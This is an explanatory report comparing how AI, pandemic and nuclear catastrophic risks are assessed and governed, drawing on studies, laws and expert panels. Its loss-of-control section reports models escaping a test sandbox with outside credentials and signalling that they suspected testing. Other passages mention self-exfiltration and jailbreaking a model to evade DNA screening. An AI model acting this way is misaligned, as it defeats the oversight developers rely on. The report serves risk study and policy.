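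Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, though a losing model might fight less hard. Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. In a game that ends on turn 20, a player also has little reason to hold back at the end, because there are no later turns in which it could lose anything.

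Jensen and colleagues asked models many short questions instead of running a few long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country the model was advising and how the scenario was worded. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, choosing from a fixed list of options. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and none chose nuclear use in more than 2%.

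GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and seems far more dangerous in Payne's. Part of the gap comes from repeated turns. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so in about 28% of games, still well short of the 64% in Payne's study. The rest presumably comes from the game itself, in which opponents escalate in return and someone has to win. Both figures depend on the test conditions, so an official deciding whether to use the model can't treat either as a fixed property of it.

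The models' answers to the escalation prompts also varied between runs, though the only deliberate change was the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness in each answer, which an engineer could turn down. But more consistent answers would not necessarily be safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

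The country the model was advising made a larger difference. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in countries' nuclear policies, which the models sometimes mentioned, rather than bias. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models were more reckless than people would have been.

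### From a game to a command system

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. The more realistic danger is that a model shapes the reports and options those humans receive.

Suppose a model wrongly recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of crises, and officers reject such advice 95% of the time. The model then causes a wrong threat in 0.5% of crises. If tired officers under time pressure reject only half of the bad advice, this rises to 5%. Researchers can use games between models to help estimate how often a model gives bad advice, but not how often officers would reject it. That requires testing whether real staff officers with a model do better or worse than officers without one. Jensen and colleagues recommend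 such research, along with tests of complete systems, since the documents and tools that a ministry connects to a model could change its answers.

The two 2026 studies also leave out much of what worries people about AI in nuclear command, such as whether a model would mistake a flock of birds for a missile, or what would happen if an attacker fed false data to a warning system. They did not test whether AI would help a country or a terrorist group build a nuclear weapon, either. Building one requires not only knowledge but also material such as enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply.

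In biology, researchers have measured how people perform with and without AI. The results suggest a small effect on novices in 2025 and probably a larger one on trained biologists now. In the nuclear field, researchers have shown that models can give unstable and sometimes alarming advice, but not that this advice makes war more likely. The experiments link AI to each field but don't link the two fields to each other, so virologists and military planners still have little reason to meet.

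### Help for defenders

Some of the evidence that AI could help an attacker comes from tests of defence. In one such test, for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

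The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic ran this exercise to see whether AI could stand in for scarce expertise, which would matter as much for designing a weapon as for stopping one. Five teams are too few to settle the question, and because every team had AI, nobody could measure how much it added. The teams also only planned how to protect crops and did not carry out their plans.

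The same overlap means that biological safeguards can also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying snake venom. A filter that blocked all questions about toxins would block such work too. Setting the filter well requires knowing which questions are dangerous and how the model responds to them, and few people know both. Biological agencies and AI developers therefore have a practical reason to work together, even if the effect on novices stays small.

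Computer security has a similar trade-off, and defenders already have results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's own test. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Both the operators of a laboratory or a missile-warning system and anyone trying to break into it could look for flaws in the same way.

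Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI will depend largely on what happens after the computer work. A browser maker can send users a fix within days, but a new vaccine must be tested in trials and manufactured. Faster design therefore helps defenders less than it might seem, unless governments also speed up testing and production. That work falls mainly to health and defence ministries, though AI developers can contribute.

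### Loss of control and other AI risks

Unlike biological and nuclear risk, loss of control doesn't require a virus or warhead. Anthropic's system card treats it separately from chemical and biological weapons, as the risk that a *misaligned* AI system, one acting against its developers' intentions, uses its access to something important in a way that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. The system would have to be able to act independently and hide what it was doing.

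Running and improving the tests for this requires expertise in software, training methods and the internal workings of AI models, rather than in viruses or uranium. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed computer environment. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by getting out. It used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes the good result harder to trust.

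The risk from misaligned AI has persisted as models have improved. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". If a misaligned system released a pathogen or attacked a warning system, biological and nuclear agencies could limit the damage, but the system could then try something else.

AI that speeds up AI research is even further from the older agencies' work. Anthropic has a threshold for this too, which includes doubling the pace of its own progress. Mowshowitz argued that the company had already reached it, citing an outside estimate of about 1.9 times, with a range that extends above 2. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If progress accelerates, biological and nuclear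 agencies will have less time to prepare for each new model, but they have no special means of slowing that progress.

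## Expert surveys and government assessments that cover all the risks

The experiments link AI to biology and, more loosely, to nuclear decision-making, but governments also need to know how the dangers compare. Since 2022, officials and expert panels have produced several reports that cover all of them. Shared assessment of this kind is the lightest degree of coordination, and US law requires it.

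### A law that requires one assessment

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a much larger defence bill. The U.S. Code gives six examples of the threats the act covers: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The list does not name AI, which falls under the last heading.

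The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the US disaster agency, must coordinate the assessment with senior officials from across the government. The Act lists these officials in sixteen groups, including the president's national security adviser, the State Department's arms control chief, the health department's head of preparedness, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NASA. Few other tasks would require an arms control official and a pandemic planner to contribute to the same document.

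The first report under the Act was due within a year, and further ones are due every ten years. Each must contain expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of possible threats that includes very unlikely ones, and a forecast of how the risk will change in the next decade. A ten-year interval is sensible for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. Congress passed the Act within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and a description of AI from that month is already too outdated to plan around.

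The senators behind the Act, Rob Portman and Gary Peters, had wanted it to do more. Their original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have given the president 90 days to set up an interagency committee on catastrophic risk, chaired jointly by a senior representative of the president and a deputy administrator of FEMA. The members would have included representatives of the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, neither of whom is on the final list. The bill also called for a review of early-warning systems.

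The final Act omits the committee and the review, and it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. Congress enacted a shared assessment instead of the permanent link between agencies that the senators had proposed.

### RAND's assessment

The department and FEMA gave the work to a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for them. RAND announced the result on 31 October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline, in a newsletter titled *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published, unclassified research on six threats. It narrowed "emerging technologies" to AI and covered engineered viruses under pandemics.

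Even this joint assessment was mostly the work of separate specialists. Two people covered AI, two covered nuclear war and two covered pandemics, and none of them worked on more than one threat. Another team of seven handled the themes that the threats had in common.

Each team answered the same questions about causes, consequences, likely changes over the next decade and possible remedies. The teams sorted consequences into deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of society or government, and loss of human capability, such as health or control over one's surroundings. If they had counted only deaths, they would have left out a scenario in which people lose control of AI but most survive.

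Willis and colleagues chose not to rank the threats on a single scale of probability, for two reasons. There is so little evidence on several of the threats that the researchers would have had low confidence in any estimate, including one from a formal survey of experts. The threats also arise in such different ways that a common scale would hide more than it revealed. For example, astronomers can calculate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but the chance of nuclear war depends on what a few leaders decide.

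Willis and colleagues traced how each catastrophe might unfold, an approach known as *storylines*. A planner can then see which steps researchers understand and where someone could intervene. For AI and nuclear war, this seems more honest than a precise-looking number. But a finance ministry can't use storylines to decide where its next million would do the most good. The Act also called for an estimate of the total risk, but Willis and colleagues don't list this among the tasks they undertook.

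| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling | Seems to be rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure; human behaviour raises it | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered viruses | Rising |
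| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, gaps on global effects | Steady or falling |
| Large asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and telescopes | Steady or falling |

The most reliable estimates are for the two threats that people are least able to cause. No estimates for AI, nuclear war or pandemics are as reliable, so a shared assessment cannot yet show a government how to divide its budget among these three.

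Willis and colleagues also list remedies at four stages, from preventing a catastrophe to recovering from it. For recovery from nuclear war, they suggest stocks of food and medical supplies and plans to keep a government running. For pandemics, they suggest developing treatments faster and communicating better with the public. For AI, they put "not applicable", because nobody knows enough about how a catastrophe would unfold. This fits the theoretical argument that shared defences fail when the AI is the adversary. But "not applicable" is too sweeping for AI risk as a whole, because the same assessment says one of AI's most serious consequences is that it worsens nuclear, pandemic and climate risks, and the usual remedies for those risks would still apply.

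Willis and colleagues judge that four factors account for the changes in risk: the pace and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that leave societies unstable, and interactions among the threats themselves. These are risk drivers, though they are not called that, and a government body found them without starting from the theory. But Willis and colleagues inferred them from a literature review and did not measure how far total risk would fall if, say, global governance improved.

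Their recommendations are correspondingly modest and do not include creating a single agency. The United States and other countries should assess these risks comprehensively, fund a coordinated research programme, talk more with each other, and adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove. They should develop plans and strategies once the evidence is adequate. A cautious official could take the last recommendation as a reason to leave AI until later, since the evidence on AI is among the weakest for the six risks.

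### What the government did next

The Act also covers the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which describe how American agencies work together before, during and after a disaster. According to the U.S. Code, the Secretary must add an annex to each plan with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe.

The planners have to assume that much of the country's critical infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments are barely working, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or cannot help for some other reason. These assumptions apply whatever the cause. A nuclear attack could create all of these conditions, and perhaps so could a pandemic or a very large cyberattack by an AI system. This is a demanding version of the all-hazards approach, and it could have been the most useful part of the Act.

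FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex's completion, and Congress should get a report within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex, so if officials never finish it, neither the exercise nor the report will come due. The original bill had given the president a year to produce the strategy.

FEMA's public list included no such annex in March 2025, more than two years after the Act passed. The seven annexes listed covered food and agriculture, power cuts, oil and chemical spills, nuclear and radiological incidents, biological incidents, evacuation, and space weather. Most deal with a single hazard, and none deals with AI. The list may be incomplete, since FEMA withholds some plans on security grounds. But a withheld annex would only partly serve its purpose, because the Act calls for campaigns to tell the public about the plans.

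The national exercises have continued without any visible connection to the Act. The political news site Legis1 describes the three most recent in its summary of a Congressional Research Service report. FEMA simulated an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest in 2022, and a hurricane in Hawaii combined with cyberattacks in Guam in 2024. The current exercise, which began in April 2026 and runs into 2027, covers the aftermath of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This is fairly close to the annex's assumptions, but Legis1 links the exercise to presidential memorandums and the administration's priorities.

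FEMA does not publish the results. The energy and health departments also run their own large exercises and have no duty to coordinate them with FEMA's, so one department may never hear what another learned. A common assessment was supposed to reduce this kind of separation.

FEMA's leaders have meanwhile taken a narrower view of their job. In September 2026 its administrator, Cameron Hamilton, defined emergency management as the coordination of emergency services to protect life, property and continuity of operations (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). This definition does not explicitly include preventing disasters. The government has also closed most of USAID, the foreign aid agency whose head is on the Act's list of officials.

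Congress received its assessment late, with a notice that the findings do not necessarily reflect the department's views. No public document shows that the assessment changed a plan or a budget. Shared assessment may still be useful, since Congress had removed the committee that might have kept asking about the findings and had set no date for the follow-up. But the American experience suggests that officials can all contribute to one report without changing how they work afterward.

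### International panels

The UN disaster office and the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, had a longer list to work from, the 302 hazards they had catalogued in 2020, which ranged from floods to computer viruses. For their 2023 study of escalation, Stauffer and colleagues used a literature review and a survey of experts to identify ten hazards that could grow into a global catastrophe. Those credited include Alan Robock, known for research on nuclear winter, and Shahar Avin, who studies risks from AI. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which encourages governments to take such risks seriously, paid for the review and the survey.

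By this count, only about 3% of known hazards have the potential to escalate that far. That helps advocates of joint planning, because an office covering ten subjects is much easier to imagine than one covering 302. But the experts chose hazards for how far they might escalate, so two that could each end a civilisation may still have no remedy in common.

In November 2026, the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan of 15 issues, five of which centred on AI. Horizon scans usually cover developments that experts think deserve more attention, so a place on the list is a poor guide to the size of a risk. A familiar danger such as an accidental nuclear launch may be missing because it is already well known. The scan is better evidence that AI now comes up repeatedly when specialists think about what could go wrong next.

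In October 2026, dozens of experts on the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented the most ambitious comparison so far. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* advertised it as a new framework for setting priorities among diverse threats. The commission estimated how many years of healthy life could be lost to each threat by 2100. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* explains that a threat had to carry a heavy burden and have known remedies to be listed. Threats below extinction level had to put at least a billion years of healthy life at risk.

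The threshold of a billion years, spread over 75 years, is about 13 million a year, only roughly half a percent of what the world already loses annually to illness and early death. Seventeen threats met it, and the full list in Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* includes climate change, smoking, high blood pressure, childhood malnutrition and income inequality.

Of the seventeen risks, the commission judged that only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI could cause human extinction. It put natural pandemics in the lower group, with obesity and air pollution. It covered engineered pandemics largely under AI, as weapons that someone might design with its help. The assessment therefore does not fully support the Center for AI Safety's grouping of AI, pandemics and nuclear war, because much depends on whether the pandemic is natural.

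The two extinction threats also overlap by definition. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission counts autonomous nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI, and the use of nuclear weapons by AI among the ways a nuclear war could start. An AI system that launched a nuclear missile would fall under both. The commission also puts loss of control over AI under "malicious use", although it could happen without anyone intending harm. Some of the links between threats in the analysis therefore result from how the commission defined its categories.

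How the extinction threats compare with the other risks depends almost entirely on their probability. If everyone alive has an average of 40 healthy years left, extinction would mean the loss of about 320 billion healthy years, not counting anyone born later. A 1% chance of extinction would then be equivalent to a certain loss of 3.2 billion years. A chance of about 0.3% would just reach the billion-year threshold, and 0.1% would fall well short. The commission considers both of its extinction threats unlikely, but in this range, how unlikely they are determines whether a health ministry should worry more about AI or tobacco.

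The commission calls for "collective action between nations and within nations", Common Dreams reports. The commission argues that no government can deal with AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics by acting only for its own people. This is a good reason for countries to cooperate on each threat, but they could do that through four separate treaties, without any cooperation between the people who work on different threats.

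The commission goes further and stresses that many of the threats are connected and should not be treated in isolation (Asianet Newsable). *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, from the Global Challenges Foundation (Orback, 2026), similarly calls the risks it covers deeply interconnected. Nobody is likely to disagree, but the claim is too general to organise a government around. High alcohol use is probably connected to poor mental health, and AI to nuclear war, but a minister still has to decide which of these connections are strong enough to need an office.

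### Forecasts of size

The most quoted estimates of these risks come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1%, and AI experts put it at 12%. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the tournament and published the results in 2023.

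The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in one of the risks. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. A catastrophe was defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The figures are medians.

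| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

By the rough calculation for healthy years, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would just exceed the Lancet Commission's threshold. Their estimate for extinction from nuclear war would fall below it, although a nuclear war that left survivors would add a great deal to the expected loss.

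Experts may give higher numbers because they know more, or because people who already fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. The two groups read each other's arguments over months of discussion, with money at stake, and still ended far apart on AI. That should lower expectations for a joint assessment office. Bringing specialists together will help if they disagree because they lack each other's information, but these participants had it.

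The figures also predate most of today's AI, because the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out. In 2025 the institute checked some of the short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI's chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had put it at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Yet the participants who did best on short-term questions were not clearly more or less worried about the long term, so accuracy on those questions does not show whose extinction forecasts to trust.

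The disagreement also affects the choice between shared and targeted measures. We can again compare two equally priced measures, one that cuts every risk by 15% and one that cuts a single risk by 30%. The table shows the reduction in percentage points, using the tournament's figures for catastrophes from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

| Measure | If superforecasters are right | If experts are right | Average of the two |
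|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: 15% off each | 1.04 | 3.45 | 2.24 |
| Targeted: 30% off AI | 0.64 | 3.60 | 2.12 |
| Targeted: 30% off nuclear war | 1.20 | 2.40 | 1.80 |

A government would do best to concentrate on nuclear war if it trusted the superforecasters, and on AI if it trusted the experts. It would choose the shared measure only if it couldn't decide which group to trust. Such measures can therefore be a reasonable compromise for people who disagree about which risk is worst.

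The shared measure's advantage is slim. If it cut each risk by 14% instead of 15%, the measure against AI would do better. It is also hard to find a shared measure that works equally well against all three risks. And adding the risks together counts some events twice, such as a pandemic that someone caused with the help of AI.

### Two safeguards against one epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of people causing an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate of the current risk was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

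The institute then asked what would happen if AI developers put strong safeguards on their models and companies that make DNA to order had to screen their customers' requests. With both measures in place, the median expert expected the risk to fall to about 0.4%, nearly back to where it started. Of all the surveys here, this one comes closest to testing a cross-domain measure, because it estimates the combined effect of a rule for AI companies and a rule for biology companies.

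The jump from 0.3% to 1.5% still reflects expert opinion rather than measurement, and experts in this field have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most of the participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the institute had published the survey. In the laboratory trial in Massachusetts, however, far fewer novices with AI succeeded than forecasters had expected.

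Even an accurate forecast would not settle whether the two safeguards need joint governance. Suppose each would stop 70% of the extra epidemics that AI makes possible. If they fail independently, 30% of 30%, or 9%, would get past both. That would cut the extra risk from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.1 and bring the total to 0.4%, the same as the experts' figure. An AI regulator and a DNA regulator could achieve this without coordinating.

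The people who inspect the two safeguards would need to communicate if the failures were linked. An attacker who could talk an AI model out of its safeguards might also use the model to disguise an order so that the screening software let it through. If half of the attackers who got past the first safeguard also got past the second, the two together would miss 15% of the extra epidemics. Inspectors who tested each safeguard separately might find no problem with either, but specialists who tested them together could find the weakness.

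The institute could have tested this by also asking how much further the risk would fall if, with both safeguards in place, AI companies and DNA suppliers had to warn each other about suspicious customers. Any drop below 0.4% would have been the experts' estimate of how much the coordination itself reduces the risk.

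## Mapping studies: how separate the institutions are and what keeps them apart

An AI company and a DNA supplier will warn each other about a suspicious customer only if they have a channel and a reason to use it. Most institutions that might provide these deal with a single danger. Researchers have looked for this separation in treaties, academic papers and company policies, and have found that it exists but varies in degree.

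### Where the law is dense and where it is missing

Rhodes and Kemp (2024) drew the broadest map in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, using information from 2019. They listed the main treaties and international organisations for eight hazards, including "unknown risks". Where governments do little, as with supervolcanoes, they listed the networks of scientists who do the work instead. They then judged what these arrangements covered and what they missed. They did not try to count every agreement, so the results are expert judgements rather than measurements.

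| Hazard | Best covered in 2019 | Main gaps in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Prevention, through many treaties and inspections | Help and recovery after a large war |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Bans on weapons, disease surveillance, laboratory safety | Inspections for biological weapons, national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| AI | Voluntary work by companies and researchers | Law on advanced AI, cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons |
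| Climate change | Emissions, adaptation, science | Extreme warming and tipping points |
| Solar geoengineering | A few non-binding decisions | Rules on research and use |
| Asteroids | Detection, warning, plans for deflection | Preparing for an impact |
| Supervolcanoes | Data-sharing among observatories | Preparation and response, with no global body in charge |

The AI row has aged the most, since the European Union and several American states now have laws on advanced AI.

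Rhodes and Kemp conclude that no central body has the power to foresee global catastrophes or to coordinate the response to them. But a central body would not fill most of the gaps in the table. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks inspectors because governments could not agree on them, and closer contact between biologists and nuclear experts would not have changed that. Its support unit had three staff in 2019, while the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 and a budget of around €70 million a year. The two treaties overlap in what they cover, so a weak regime can evidently exist alongside a strong one for years without gaining any of its powers.

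Three of the rows, read together, make the best case for joint work. Nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes all threaten harvests, and specialists in all three fields leave most of the aftermath to general disaster agencies. Yet the UN disaster office they all rely on, and its main agreement, the Sendai Framework, concentrate on natural disasters well short of a global catastrophe. A nuclear specialist who looked only at nuclear treaties could easily miss this gap.

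The institutions that govern biological risk work together more than their separate treaties suggest. Rhodes and Kemp put pandemics and biological weapons in one chapter because so many of the same organisations deal with both. The WHO, its counterpart for animal health and the UN's food agency share an early-warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people. They also regularly send staff to meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention. Some equipment also serves more than one field, since the seismic sensors that detect nuclear tests may also pick up signs of volcanic unrest.

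### How the research divides

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people who study these risks draw on the same sources. The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They compared these using *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works.

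A shared source counts for more when fewer documents cite it. A report that only four documents in the collection cite adds 1/4 to the strength of the link between any two of them, while a book that 200 documents cite adds 1/200. Without this weighting, any two papers that borrowed a definition from the same well-known book would look closely related.

After removing irrelevant material, Jehn and colleagues had 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including AI, pandemics, climate change, governance and food security. There was no cluster on nuclear war. Roughly half of the original documents shared few or no sources with the main group.

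The search terms explain part of this separation, so it is weaker evidence of silos than it first appears. Scholars had studied nuclear war for more than half a century before "existential risk" entered the literature in 2002, and many have never needed the phrase. Some of the unconnected documents also had missing or faulty reference lists in the catalogue. Every cluster shared at least a few sources with the others, and papers in the pandemics cluster discussed AI as both a help and a danger. In 2020, output on pandemics rose while output in every other cluster fell or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that some researchers changed subject when Covid-19 arrived, which would have been difficult if the fields had little in common.

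A wider gap may lie between these researchers and the diplomats who might act on their comparisons of catastrophes. About a quarter of the publications each year focus on AI. But Boyd and Wilson, whom Jehn and colleagues cite, found in 2020 that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the UN's digital library concerned nuclear war. The two groups had focused on different dangers, though diplomats have presumably paid more attention to AI since then.

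### The same pattern in AI

AI companies had a chance to avoid the older divisions, since one model can give advice on viruses, computer code and nuclear physics. But Mengesha found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still treat each hazard separately. The policies are fairly strong on prevention. They set capability thresholds, name the people or committees who decide, and commit the company to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

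The policies are much weaker on what happens if prevention fails. For example, Mengesha finds no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself further. This would be worse than an ordinary security breach but not yet a catastrophe. OpenAI's models came fairly close to this in the Hugging Face attack. Mengesha argues from examples and did not count clauses systematically, so the finding is better evidence that gaps exist than of how many there are.

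Older regimes have worked out in advance who should notify whom, as in the WHO's 24-hour rule for outbreaks. Nuclear regulators share a standard scale for the severity of accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during one. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, in *A system under stress*, describe a similar rule for asteroids, under which countries mobilise a coordinated response once the chance of an impact exceeds 1%. They note that no comparable arrangement exists for a collapse of the Atlantic current that helps keep Europe warm, which they consider much more likely. But each of these procedures covers only a single field.

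The United Nations has recently repeated the division. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and in August 2025 it created a 40-member one on AI. The nuclear panel studies what a war would do to the climate, crops and public health. The AI panel assesses the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. Neither is responsible for studying whether military AI could help start a nuclear war.

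Two panels are still a reasonable choice. Someone who models smoke in the upper atmosphere has little to contribute to a study of chatbots. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the nuclear panel, and if it had also covered AI, their objections might have delayed work on both subjects. A small joint inquiry would be able to study AI and nuclear command without merging the panels, provided that governments let it examine military systems. Even the World Internet Conference, which calls for separate efforts on AI to become "closely connected joint action", left military AI out of its 2026 study.

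### What specialists said when they met

The most direct evidence of how separate these fields are comes from people who tried to connect them. The Federation of American Scientists held six roundtables on AI and global security in 2025 and 2026. More than 300 people took part in the project's workshops, and *Converging Risks* reported its findings in May 2026. The organisers had noticed that nuclear experts talked about command systems, biosecurity experts about weapon design and cybersecurity experts about automated attacks, with no shared framework or language.

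This is informed testimony, but the organisers set up the project because they already believed the fields were too separate. They also arranged five of the six roundtables by subject and kept only the last for connections between all the subjects. Specialists may find it easier to make progress on one subject at a time.

To give the groups a common language, the Federation used a formula from American security planning:

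risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Threat* means the people or systems that could cause harm, along with their intentions and abilities. *Vulnerability* means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and *consequence* means the damage that follows. Polio vaccination, for example, made people less vulnerable and gave the virus fewer chances to spread, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus survived.

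The formula helps to explain why separate agencies might underestimate how much AI adds to risk. If AI raises each of the three factors by 20%, the total risk rises by about 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. An intelligence agency that watches only threats would see a rise of only 20%, as would a regulator that watches only vulnerabilities.

However, the Federation warns against treating the formula as a literal equation, since the factors affect each other. Attackers look for new weaknesses when defenders fix the old ones. AI can also blur the line between threat and vulnerability. If poor oversight lets an AI system pursue its own goals, the vulnerability has created the threat, and an analyst who estimated the two separately would get the risk wrong.

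The participants' views on government capacity are more useful in practice. In their view, few officials understand both AI models and their agencies' work, so agencies rely on contractors and outside suppliers. Different branches of the armed forces test AI with different measures and against different threats, which makes it hard to judge how their systems would behave together. Some organisations measure success by how many AI systems they deploy, which rewards speed over careful testing.

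The Federation recommends expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. It also wants a reserve of outside experts who already have security clearance, so that agencies do not have to wait for ordinary hiring in a crisis. Health, energy and defence officials could all use the same testers and experts, which is a good argument for shared measures. Each agency would remain in charge of its own field.

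### What keeps the fields apart

The institutions are separate partly for legal reasons. International organisations can make rules only on subjects their members have given them. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has held summits on AI since 2017, but it can regulate only telecommunications, such as radio. Rhodes and Kemp note that lawyers could argue for a wider reading of its mandate that takes in many AI systems. They thought this politically unlikely, because earlier attempts to give the agency a larger role in governing the internet had met resistance.

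Funding is similarly divided. In the US Congress, one appropriations subcommittee funds the agency that maintains nuclear warheads, another funds the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a third funds the Commerce Department's AI testers. Each subcommittee has its own spending ceiling, so a member who thinks $10 million would do more good in AI testing than in warhead maintenance cannot simply transfer it. The theoretical argument for a single budget depends on someone being able to make this transfer. Mineur and colleagues observe that philanthropic funders often divide their grants in the same way, so private money does not always fill the gap.

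Secrecy can prevent specialists from finding out that they have something to discuss. An intelligence analyst who hears of a new biological programme may be unable to tell an AI expert who lacks clearance, and the AI expert does not know to ask. Secrecy also hindered Rhodes and Kemp, who thought that cooperation between intelligence agencies might be a vital part of governing catastrophic risks but could not find out how much of it there was.

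Even people who are free to talk may disagree about what counts as a reason to worry. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three ideas of safety in debates about AI, which focus on accidents in complicated systems, human attackers, and AI systems that resist control. Experts with these different concerns all use the word "safety" but recommend different tools. Experts also expect different kinds of evidence. A medical researcher may want a controlled trial, whereas a nuclear strategist has to rely on simulations because there is no past war between nuclear powers to study. The researcher may think the strategist is guessing, and the strategist may think it is reckless to wait for a trial.

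The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa showed the harm such a divide can do. Rhodes and Kemp describe the failure to include social scientists in the international response as a key weakness. Doctors knew that victims' bodies were infectious, but they also needed people who understood why families would not give up traditional burials.

A health ministry can employ virologists who know as much as anyone about a virus, but the people who know most about a new AI model usually work for the company that sells it, which has commercial reasons to keep some of that knowledge to itself. Governments also depend on these companies for the AI systems they use. In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over how the military could use the company's models. The Federation cites this as an example of the trouble that can arise when one organisation relies on a system that another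 builds.

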